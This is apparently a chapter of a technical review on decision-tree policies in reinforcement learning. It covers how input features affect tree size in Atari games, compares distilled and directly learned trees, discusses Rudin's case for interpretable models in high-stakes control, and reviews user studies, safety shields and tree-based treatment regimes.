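CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander describe each state with two to eight numbers, which the tasks' designers chose because they matter for control. Many other tasks give the agent far more numbers. In Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, the agent usually sees the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, hardly any of which means anything by itself.

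### Testing single pixels

Suppose the screen is black except for a ball one pixel in size, and the agent should move up whenever the ball is in the upper half. Each test checks whether a certain pixel is lit. If it is, the tree has found the ball, but if not, it has ruled out only one of 7,056 positions. On the path where every tested pixel is dark, the tree needs at least 3,528 tests, because it can't choose an action until it has ruled out every position in one half of the screen. If the input includes the ball's height, the tree needs only one test.

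The task is easier with a larger ball. If the ball covers two by four pixels, each negative test rules out up to eight positions, and the minimum falls to 441 tests. Adding a second moving object makes the task harder, because the tree may have to find that object separately for every position of the first. Each leaf is also fitted only to frames in which the objects are in the positions that lead to it, so what the tree learns about one position doesn't carry over to others. A convolutional network, the usual choice for images, avoids this by applying the same small filters across the whole screen.

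VIPER's Pong tree, the best-known distilled tree for a video game, avoided this problem because its input is seven numbers instead of the screen. Its 384 tests therefore don't indicate how large a tree that takes pixels as input would be.

### Comparing two positions

Coordinates do not solve everything. Suppose the agent should move its paddle up when the ball is above it, and both can be at any of 84 heights. On a chart with the ball's height on one axis and the paddle's on the other, the boundary between the two actions is a diagonal. A test on a single coordinate can only cut the chart horizontally or vertically, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase:

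1. If the ball is at height 1, don't move up.
2. Otherwise, if the paddle is at height 1, move up.
3. Otherwise, both are at height 2 or more. Repeat the two tests with height 2, and so on.

For $n$ heights this takes $2(n-1)$ tests, or 166 for 84 heights. No tree with single-coordinate tests can be smaller, because every step of the staircase needs its own leaf on each side of the diagonal. The longest path is also 166 tests. Splitting the heights in half each time shortens the longest path to 14 tests but increases the total to 249.

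If the input includes the difference between the two heights, a single test replaces the staircase of tests. A test on a weighted sum of features is called oblique, and a difference is the simplest case, with weights of 1 and −1. Subtracting an object's previous position from its current one also gives its speed.

A good policy may not need the full staircase. If the paddle is long enough that an error of up to eight pixels does no harm, about 20 tests are enough. How much worse a tree performs without differences as inputs therefore depends on the game and must be measured by experiment.

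### Atari games with objects as input

Several groups have run such experiments with OCAtari, a tool that reads the positions of a game's objects from the console's memory. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, gave these positions to a distillation method called INTERPRETER. It adds the difference between each pair of features to the input, then runs DAgger or VIPER with CART. It also removes features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle, and prints the tree as a short Python program.

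With 16 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees beat their teacher networks on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat them on six of eight games. Without the differences, no tree came close to the teacher, even with many nodes. Everything else stayed the same, including the teacher, the fitting algorithm and the size limits, so this is good evidence that the input matters. But a tree of 64 nodes has only about 32 tests, far fewer than an exact staircase needs, so much larger trees with single-feature tests might still come close.

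One of the Pong programs has seven comparisons, four of which use differences, and scores 15.5 out of 21. It mostly checks how far the paddle is above or below the ball.

On the original Atari Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that VIPER and DAgger gave trees of about the same quality for their size, whereas Bastani and colleagues had found VIPER's Pong trees to be far smaller. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including the new kind of test. If that is the reason, part of VIPER's original advantage came from coping better with an awkward input.

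Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the same idea on networks as well as trees. Their agents, called SCoBots, first compute named relations between objects, such as distances and speeds. The researchers then train a small network on these relations and use VIPER to distil it into a tree. Without the relations, the networks did clearly worse on only one of nine games, but the trees did worse on six. A network can compute a difference by giving one input a positive weight and another a negative one, whereas a tree that splits on one input at a time needs many splits to approximate it.

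The table compares SCoBots with convolutional networks that learned from the screen. A person had removed the features that seemed unimportant in each game:

| Game | Random play | Human | Network on the screen | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,043 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
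| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 2,411 |

SCoBots do about as well as the networks, but in some games the networks themselves play poorly. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, both are far below human level, so a tree can match its teacher without playing well. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark that includes trees of 4 to 128 nodes. Some of the benchmark's policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

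The same benchmark scores policies on measures of interpretability that need no human judges, and the number of inputs predicted these scores better than any other factor. Part of this relationship follows directly from including neural networks in the benchmark, because a network's formula contains every input, while a tree can ignore most of them.

### Choosing the features

Adding the difference between every pair of features makes the input much wider. In INTERPRETER's version of Seaquest, 172 features give 14,706 differences, and the computer ran out of memory. Removing constant features left 54, with 1,431 differences. The researchers counted runs that ran out of memory as random play, so part of the benefit they report from removing features is that the program could finish.

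Many of these differences have no natural meaning. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height. In another experiment, INTERPRETER copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80. The resulting program reproduces the rule perfectly but is much harder to read, because all five of its tests subtract another quantity, such as the number of days since planting or the weight of the grain, from the amount of nitrogen. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences remain easy for people to understand, which is true of the distance between a ball and a paddle but not of these examples.

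A tree also cannot use what the input leaves out. The submarine in Seaquest can run out of oxygen, so an agent that cannot see the oxygen level cannot learn when to surface. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the maze walls as background, although the player has to find a way around them.

Including a feature can also cause problems. The opponent in Pong follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is more than 99% correlated with the height of the ball. Because the tree's features had names, Delfosse and colleagues could see that their agent was mostly following the opponent's paddle. When they made the opponent invisible, both this agent and the network that learned from the screen fell to the level of random play. After they removed the opponent from the input and retrained the agent, it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

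Better features do not fix every failure. In Tennis, no INTERPRETER tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. The researchers then distilled a 32-node program for each side of the court, upper and lower, and added a test that chooses between them. This combination beat the single 64-node tree. The test uses the difference between the two players' vertical positions, which the single tree could also have used at its root. Since the input and size were almost the same, the single tree did worse because of how it was trained. CART probably chose a worse first split.

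### How large the trees become

The multi-drone study *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* shows how large trees can become when the aim is to copy a network closely. Five to seven drones search for targets on a grid and send each other messages. Each drone has its own tree, fitted to 100,000 recorded decisions, with 50 designed features as input:

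| Depth limit | Tests per drone | Recorded decisions per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 1,800 | about 56 |
| 20 | about 4,200 | about 24 |

Even with a depth limit of 15, checking the policies of five drones means going through about 9,000 tests.

In the drone study, trees given the designed features agreed with the network in 97.9% of cases, compared with 78.2% for trees given the 14 raw observations. Many of the designed features are relations, such as the distance to the nearest target, which accounts for 18% of all tests, more than any other feature. However, the designed features also include messages from other drones, which the network uses, while the raw observations contain only position, velocity and local sensing. The gain of 19.7 percentage points therefore does not measure the value of relations alone.

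Even at 97.9% agreement, about four of each drone's actions differ in a 200-step episode. The study does not show how small a tree could be if it only had to fly the drones well.

Distilled trees can also grow large when the input is small. On MountainCar, which has two inputs, the distilled trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* grew to as many as 340 leaves when the limit allowed it, although an evolved tree with six tests solves the task. CART keeps splitting as long as it can separate the teacher's actions, so the size of an unrestricted copy depends mostly on how irregular the teacher's decisions are. The trees in the drone study used only 32 to 38 of their 50 features but still had thousands of tests.

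### Single-leaf trees in ReShap

At the other extreme, some trees have no tests. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled networks that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Two of their trees are single leaves, one that always takes action 8 in Ms. Pac-Man and one that always takes action 4 in Road Runner.

The cause is the teacher, not the distillation. Each tree copies a network trained with A2C that took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 states in Ms. Pac-Man and 278,159 in Road Runner). The trees agree with their teachers in all of these states and keep all of their return, so these scores mean little without the teacher's own return. Qian and colleagues rightly treat the two cases as uninformative.

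Trees distilled from networks trained with PPO and DQN achieved almost exactly the teacher's return in Ms. Pac-Man, and 103% and 99% of it in Road Runner. A convolutional network first turns the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those rather than pixels, so these results don't contradict the argument about pixels.

The games' settings may also have contributed to the high scores. The experiments used an older version of the games, which lacks the random repetition of actions that newer versions add to prevent overfitting. Without this randomness, episodes of the same game can be very similar, so the trees may have been tested on many of the same states they were trained on.

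### Whether a tree over learned features is readable

In one Ms. Pac-Man tree, a typical path tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends in action 7. These steps are easy to follow, but a person looking at the screen can't tell what value feature 13 will have. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. They had a language model explain the decision, and it essentially reported that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

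The full policy maps the screen to an action, so it includes both the convolutional network and the tree. Only the tree is readable, and the network may already have done most of the computation needed to choose an action. A proof about the tree would likewise cover only what happens after the network has computed its 16 numbers. It could show that the agent never takes action 7 when feature 13 is low, but not that the agent avoids ghosts.

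Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to depth 3, but the reported returns come from the full versions. This applies to their LunarLander trees too, although those are easier to read because they test physical quantities such as vertical speed. The LunarLander trees kept less of the teacher's return, between 46% and 82%. The more readable trees were therefore worse copies in these experiments, but the tasks differ too much to say that the features caused this.

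A neural network can also compute features that have names. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a version of SCoBots in which a network learns, without labelled examples, to find the objects on the screen, and a set of readable rules chooses the action. Researchers can't read the object detector, but they can check its output, for example by comparing the ball position it gives with the ball on the screen. The policy is readable as long as the detector is right, and researchers can measure how often it is.

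Detection errors add up when a decision depends on several objects. If a detector misses each object 5% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four objects that a path tests in only 81% of cases. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with this error rate and with positions that were off by a few pixels. The agents did about as well as without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. But they were neural networks, so the experiment does not show how well a tree with sharp thresholds would perform. Delfosse and colleagues also report that replacing OCAtari with a learned detector after training lowers performance, and that training with the learned detector from the start helps.

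### Direct learning from wide inputs

Every tree that makes the right choice for each ball position needs at least 3,528 pixel tests, regardless of how it was learned. Direct learning can use fewer tests only by choosing a different policy that needs less information, as the best small tree for the slippery maze does.

Searching directly also becomes harder as the input grows. With Seaquest's 54 features and ten thresholds for each, there are 540 possible tests and about $10^{19}$ ways to fill the seven test nodes of a full depth-3 tree. Adding the differences raises the number of tests to 14,850 and the number of ways to fill the tree to about $10^{29}$. CART compares all the tests once at each node, so its work grows only in proportion to the number of tests. This gives distillation a practical advantage over exact search when the input has many features.

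Another option is to learn the features directly, along with the tree. In *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for RL tasks with visual inputs*, Custode and Iacca (2022) evolved both parts of the pipeline together, using no neural network for either. On Atari games, their pipelines did about as well as opaque methods when each action lasted a fixed number of frames, but performance fell when the number of frames varied at random. The results with random timing are the better test, because a policy may do well in a predictable game partly because its timing suits that game.

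In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) also worked without a teacher. They evolved small programs that can use ready-made image operations, and many of these programs were competitive with the best methods of the time. The programs are not trees, and a single operation can process the whole screen, so they do not have to test one pixel at a time. People still had to choose the operations, much as INTERPRETER's designers chose to supply differences.

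None of these experiments compares a directly learned tree with a distilled one on the same object features. But they show that whether a small tree works at all can depend on its features, so a comparison of the two methods has to give both trees the same input.

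## Evidence on trust in high-stakes control

People who rely on a policy to steer a car or treat a patient need grounds for trusting it beyond a good average return. In the best-known argument on this subject, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions need inherently interpretable models, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute. Her main examples are predictions in courts and hospitals, not policies that act over many steps, but Vos and Verwer cite her in their case for tree policies.

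### Rudin's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first, and it must be wrong in some cases. If it were always right, it could replace the original.
2. People can't tell which cases those are. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
3. An explanation can predict the model's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.
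4. A readable model can usually perform as well as an opaque one if someone makes the effort to build it.

Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally good readable one exists. A weaker version of this rule would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task.

Rudin's example of an explanation that gives the wrong reason is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores fairly well and still be wrong about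 how COMPAS computes them.

COMPAS is also her main example of equal performance. It uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could find and correct errors in the data.

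Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that what counts as readable depends on the field. She also acknowledges that some high-stakes task may need an opaque model, though she has not come across such a task.

### Which trees the argument applies to

A distilled tree that replaces its teacher network meets Rudin's demand for an interpretable model, because the tests in the tree then determine the actions. A reader can inspect it as closely as a directly learned tree of the same size and kind. Rudin's objection to explaining black-box models applies only if the network still chooses the actions.

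She also criticizes greedy algorithms such as CART, which may use 200 conditions where five would be enough. Most distilled trees have this problem, as do directly learned trees that are grown greedily, such as those of CQI.

### How a 95% agreement rate can mislead

Suppose a network drives a car, and a test set contains 1,000 states, 50 of which have a person on the road. The network brakes in those 50 states and in no others. A tree that never brakes agrees with the network in 95% of the states but hits every person. A tree that brakes for every person and also brakes needlessly in 50 other states has the same agreement rate, but its errors only inconvenience the passengers.

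If the first tree replaces the network, a few simulated episodes will expose its flaw. The danger is greater when the tree is used only to describe the network. Suppose instead that the network never brakes and the tree brakes for every person. They still agree in 95% of the states, and an auditor who reads the tree will approve a lethal network.

Testing the 50 emergencies separately is much better, but 50 is a small sample. Even if the tree and network agree in all of them, the true rate of disagreement in emergencies could still be almost 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no disagreements about one time in 20.

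Real policies show the same mismatch between agreement and return. Qian and colleagues copied a DQN network for LunarLander with a tree and with logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features:

| Copy | Agrees with the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The copy that agreed with the network less often achieved more than four times the return of the other copy. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That is right for a copy meant to replace the network, but it would be a mistake for one meant to describe it, because a copy that lands twice as well as the network misrepresents how the network lands.

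### If the readable policy performs worse

Rudin's rule applies only when a readable model performs equally well, so it doesn't cover cases where the readable model performs worse. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), however, warns that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in a high-stakes decision.

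That warning does not by itself favour readable models, since an opaque model may make fewer errors. The case for readability depends on whether it helps people catch errors before they do harm, which experiments must test.

The performance gap in control varies widely. Mansour and colleagues proved that some shallow tree is optimal for one family of mazes. But on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the return of a distilled tree with up to 1,024 leaves was over 40% lower than its teacher's.

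*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) gives an example from driving, using ICCTs, the directly trained trees with a short formula at each leaf. In a simulation of a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, a car has to join from a ramp, cross the traffic and leave by a later exit. The table gives the average return over ten episodes and the total number of unsafe lane changes:

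| Policy | Parameters | Return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 4 leaves, two features per formula | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree with 4 leaves, one feature per formula | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The best tree matches the networks, which supports Rudin's premise about performance. But a readable policy can still be unsafe. The other four-leaf tree is at least as easy to read, yet it made 30 unsafe lane changes, more than any network. Its return was only 6% lower than the best tree's, so a buyer could not have detected the problem from the tree's size or return.

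### If the reader can't read the tree

Vos and Verwer call size-limited trees *simulatable*, meaning a person can work out the model's output by hand in reasonable time. They infer this from the trees' small size and do not test it. Kohler and colleagues cite Lipton's warning that a compact neural network can be easier to simulate than a deep tree.

Even a person who follows a path correctly may misunderstand it. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023), a reply to the case for interpretable models, discusses a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions using five yes/no features. For one position, the path from root to leaf tests all five, and a reader would naturally give all five answers as the reason for the result. But the values of features 3 and 5 are enough to determine the result, which stays the same for all eight combinations of the other three.

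Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a proof that, for any number of features, some tree has a path that tests all of them when one would be enough. This redundancy also occurs in policies. For example, the root test of the four-path CartPole tree is nearly redundant.

This objection weakens the claim that trees explain themselves more than it weakens the case for using them. A program can quickly remove tests from a tree's path until every remaining one is needed, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves count this as a reason to use trees. A doctor or engineer should get the reduced list along with the path.

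### If a partial explanation is enough

Some users only need to know why a system forbids an action. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this need. In their system a neural network goes on acting, but a shield blocks any action that is too dangerous. The shield comes from a model of the safety-relevant part of the task. For each action $a$ in state $s$, a program computes the risk of an accident within $h$ steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards:

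$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{accident from } s' \text{ within } h-1 \text{ steps})$$

The user sets the highest acceptable risk. A state is "safe" if every action stays within that limit, "critical" if only some do, and "dangerous" if none does. It is "unsafe" if the accident has already happened. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action.

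A shield is normally a huge table, which is no easier to read than a network. A single tree for the whole table would also be too large, since it would have to list every permitted action in every state. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into levels. Suppose a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7:

1. A first tree sorts states by risk. It classifies this one as critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
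2. A second tree covers only the states at that leaf. It permits only braking, because the distance is below 5 metres.
3. If the user asks why the car can't keep its speed, a third tree shows what would follow. The car would reach position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

Rudin's objection applies much less here. The trees describe the shield instead of the network, and safety depends on the shield, so a misleading explanation would confuse the user without allowing a dangerous action. However, the trees don't tell the user why the network chose one permitted action over another. The method also needs a correct model of the dangers. Rieder and colleagues report explanations several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, but their size doesn't show how well people understand them.

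### What people can do with a tree

Most papers on tree policies measure a policy's size instead of testing it with people. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic count leaves and say user studies are still necessary. Kohler and colleagues measure how much time and memory a computer needs to run a policy. A few researchers have run tests with people.

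*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which 15 participants each received a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network for CartPole, and worked out what each policy would do in five states. The researchers had simplified the network to make the arithmetic easier. Participants still rated the tree and the list as clearly more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished faster with them (p < 0.0001). The statistical tests cover ratings and time, but not whether the answers were correct.

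*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* scored how accurately 34 participants could calculate the acceleration and lane change that a driving policy would choose. They did this three times for each of three formats: a tree, the same tree written out as a paragraph, and a network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and rated it as more interpretable (both p < 0.001). The paragraph did about as well as the tree, so the advantage seems to come from the simple rules rather than the diagram. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic helped.

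Both studies asked people to do a network's arithmetic by hand, which nobody would do in practice. A fairer comparison is between a tree and a good description in words. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) makes this comparison in a study with 231 participants. Each watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway and predicted its next actions in four situations, first without help and then with one of four explanations: a tree, a text, a simplified text or a program.

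Participants predicted about 1.1 more of the four situations correctly with the tree than with the text, and 1.3 more than with the simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. However, people with little computing experience predicted better with the simplified text. The best format therefore depends on the reader, and people may not prefer the explanation that helps them most.

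Ratings can also depend on factors unrelated to the policy. Before the task, some participants saw the policy reach the finish line, while others saw the same policy crash. Those who saw it succeed had a better attitude towards the explanation afterwards, but the two groups' predictions and stated trust did not differ significantly.

In the newest and weakest of these studies, Qian and colleagues showed 50 people one tree for Ms. Pac-Man, asked four questions about its actions, and recorded answers, response times and trust ratings. They tested no other model for comparison, so the results can't show that the tree improved understanding or trust. It is also unclear which tree the participants saw. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in the paper first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the feature values in its worked example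 are all below 12.

### Whether people prefer one kind of tree

None of these studies gave people a directly learned tree and a distilled one of the same size:

| Study | Origin of the tree | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* | learned directly | rule list, simplified network |
| *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* | learned directly | paragraph, network |
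| *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* | written by a person | text, simplified text, program |
| Qian and colleagues | distilled | nothing |

Whether a tree was learned directly or distilled should not affect how easily someone can follow a single decision, because two trees with the same shape and the same kind of tests take the same steps to follow. It could affect how well someone understands the whole policy, for example if one method tends to choose tests that form a more sensible pattern, but nobody has measured this.

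The researchers behind the ICCT driving trees had both kinds available. They compared the returns of directly trained trees and trees distilled with DAgger, with one fixed output per leaf in both cases. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard errors:

| Task | Leaves, direct and distilled | Trained directly | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 32 and 32 | 984 ± 10 | 777 ± 54 |
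| LunarLander, continuous | 32 and 32 | 192 ± 11 | 185 ± 17 |
| Keeping a lane | 16 and 16 | 374 ± 56 | 395 ± 14 |
| Ring road, one lane | 16 and 16 | 120.5 ± 0.5 | 121.5 ± 0.01 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 16 and 31 | 1,272 ± 4 | 1,249 ± 3 |
| Figure-eight road | 16 and 16 | 1,004 ± 27 | 1,114 ± 10 |

Among trees of equal size, the directly trained tree performed clearly better on the pole task, while the distilled tree performed clearly better on the figure-eight road. On the multi-lane ring road, the directly trained tree performed slightly better with about half as many leaves. A buyer therefore has no general reason from these results to trust one kind of tree more than the other.

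The studies also didn't test whether people can find faults in a policy, which is the ability Rudin's argument depends on most. In all four, people were asked to predict what a policy would do. Someone can correctly predict that a tree will change lanes without noticing that the lane change is unsafe. The closest test is the question about left-right symmetry in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Researchers could test this directly by planting a dangerous rule in some of the policies and counting how many people find it when given a tree, a network with its explanation, or only recordings of the policy in action.

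### Treatment rules from patient records

Medicine is a good test case because the stakes are high and nobody can try out a half-trained policy on patients. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules, one for each stage of treatment, for choosing the next treatment based on the patient's history. In *Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Tao, Wang and Almirall (2018) learn these rules as decision trees and apply the method to adolescents with substance use disorders.

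The difficulty is that each record contains only the outcome of the treatment that the patient received. The method therefore estimates a score for every patient $i$ and every treatment $a$:

$$\hat\mu_i(a) = \hat m_a(x_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]}{\hat p_a(x_i)}\left(y_i - \hat m_a(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the patient's history, $a_i$ the treatment received and $y_i$ the outcome. The model $\hat m_a$ predicts the outcome under treatment $a$, and the model $\hat p_a$ estimates how likely doctors were to choose that treatment for a patient with this history.

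Suppose doctors give treatment A to a quarter of patients like this one. The first model predicts an outcome of 60 under A and 50 under B. The patient received A and had an outcome of 70. The score for B is 50, and the score for A is $60 + (70-60)/0.25 = 100$. A score of 100 is far too high for one patient, but the three in four similar patients who did not receive A get no correction to their scores for A. The average over many patients is correct if either of the two models is correct, provided the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

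The tree then grows like a CART tree, except that it picks the split with the highest average score instead of the purest groups. These invented averages show one step, with half the patients in each group:

| Group | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 64 | 58 |
| Older patients | 50 | 57 |
| All patients | 57 | 57.5 |

Without a split, the best rule gives everyone B, for an average of 57.5. Splitting by age gives A to the younger patients and B to the older ones, for an average of 60.5. The method makes the split if the gain of 3 is above a chosen minimum.

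When treatment has several stages, the method starts with the last one. After building a tree for that stage, it estimates how each patient would have fared if the last treatment had followed the tree, and uses these estimates as the outcomes for the stage before. *Stochastic Tree Search for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Sun and Wang, 2021) keeps this backward order but replaces the greedy splits with a random search over whole trees.

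This is direct learning, because the tree isn't trained to copy a teacher. The two models used to compute the scores can be opaque, but only the tree chooses treatments. A doctor can read the tree and see, for example, that it ignores an allergy. Judging whether the tree works is harder, because the evidence depends on the two models.

### When nobody can collect new data

When only fixed patient records are available, many of the practical differences between learning a tree directly and distilling one disappear. DAgger and VIPER run the student during training, which here would mean treating patients with an unfinished tree. Without that step, distillation can only copy a teacher on recorded patients. DTPO, SYMPOL and evolutionary search need a simulator, so they can't be used either.

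Distillation also loses its main advantage, that fitting a tree to labelled examples is much easier than searching for one with a high return. When there is only one treatment stage and every patient-treatment pair has a score, a tree's estimated return is the sum of the scores for the treatments it assigns. Choosing a tree by estimated return is then no harder than copying a teacher.

With two treatments, direct learning and distillation can become the same calculation. Suppose the teacher always picks the treatment with the higher score, and each disagreement is weighted by the difference between the two scores, as in VIPER. The tree with the smallest weighted disagreement then has the highest total score. In practice, the teacher is more likely to be a network trained on the same records, and a tree that copies it also copies its errors. The scores above can use the doctors' recorded choices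 to correct a poor outcome model, so direct learning is the better default for a decision with few stages.

It still shares a problem with imitation. The second-stage tree is fitted to the patients who reached that stage under their doctors' earlier decisions. A new first-stage rule would send different patients there, and a small tree may have used its tests on the wrong patients, much as VIPER's trees did with states on FrozenLake.

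Whether a tree is learned directly or distilled from a neural network, testing it on patients would require a new clinical trial. Existing records provide direct evidence only from patients who happened to receive the treatments the tree recommends. If doctors had chosen between two treatments at random at each stage, about 250 of 1,000 patients would match a given two-stage rule, and about one would match a ten-stage rule. Estimates for long regimes therefore depend almost entirely on models rather than on matching patients.
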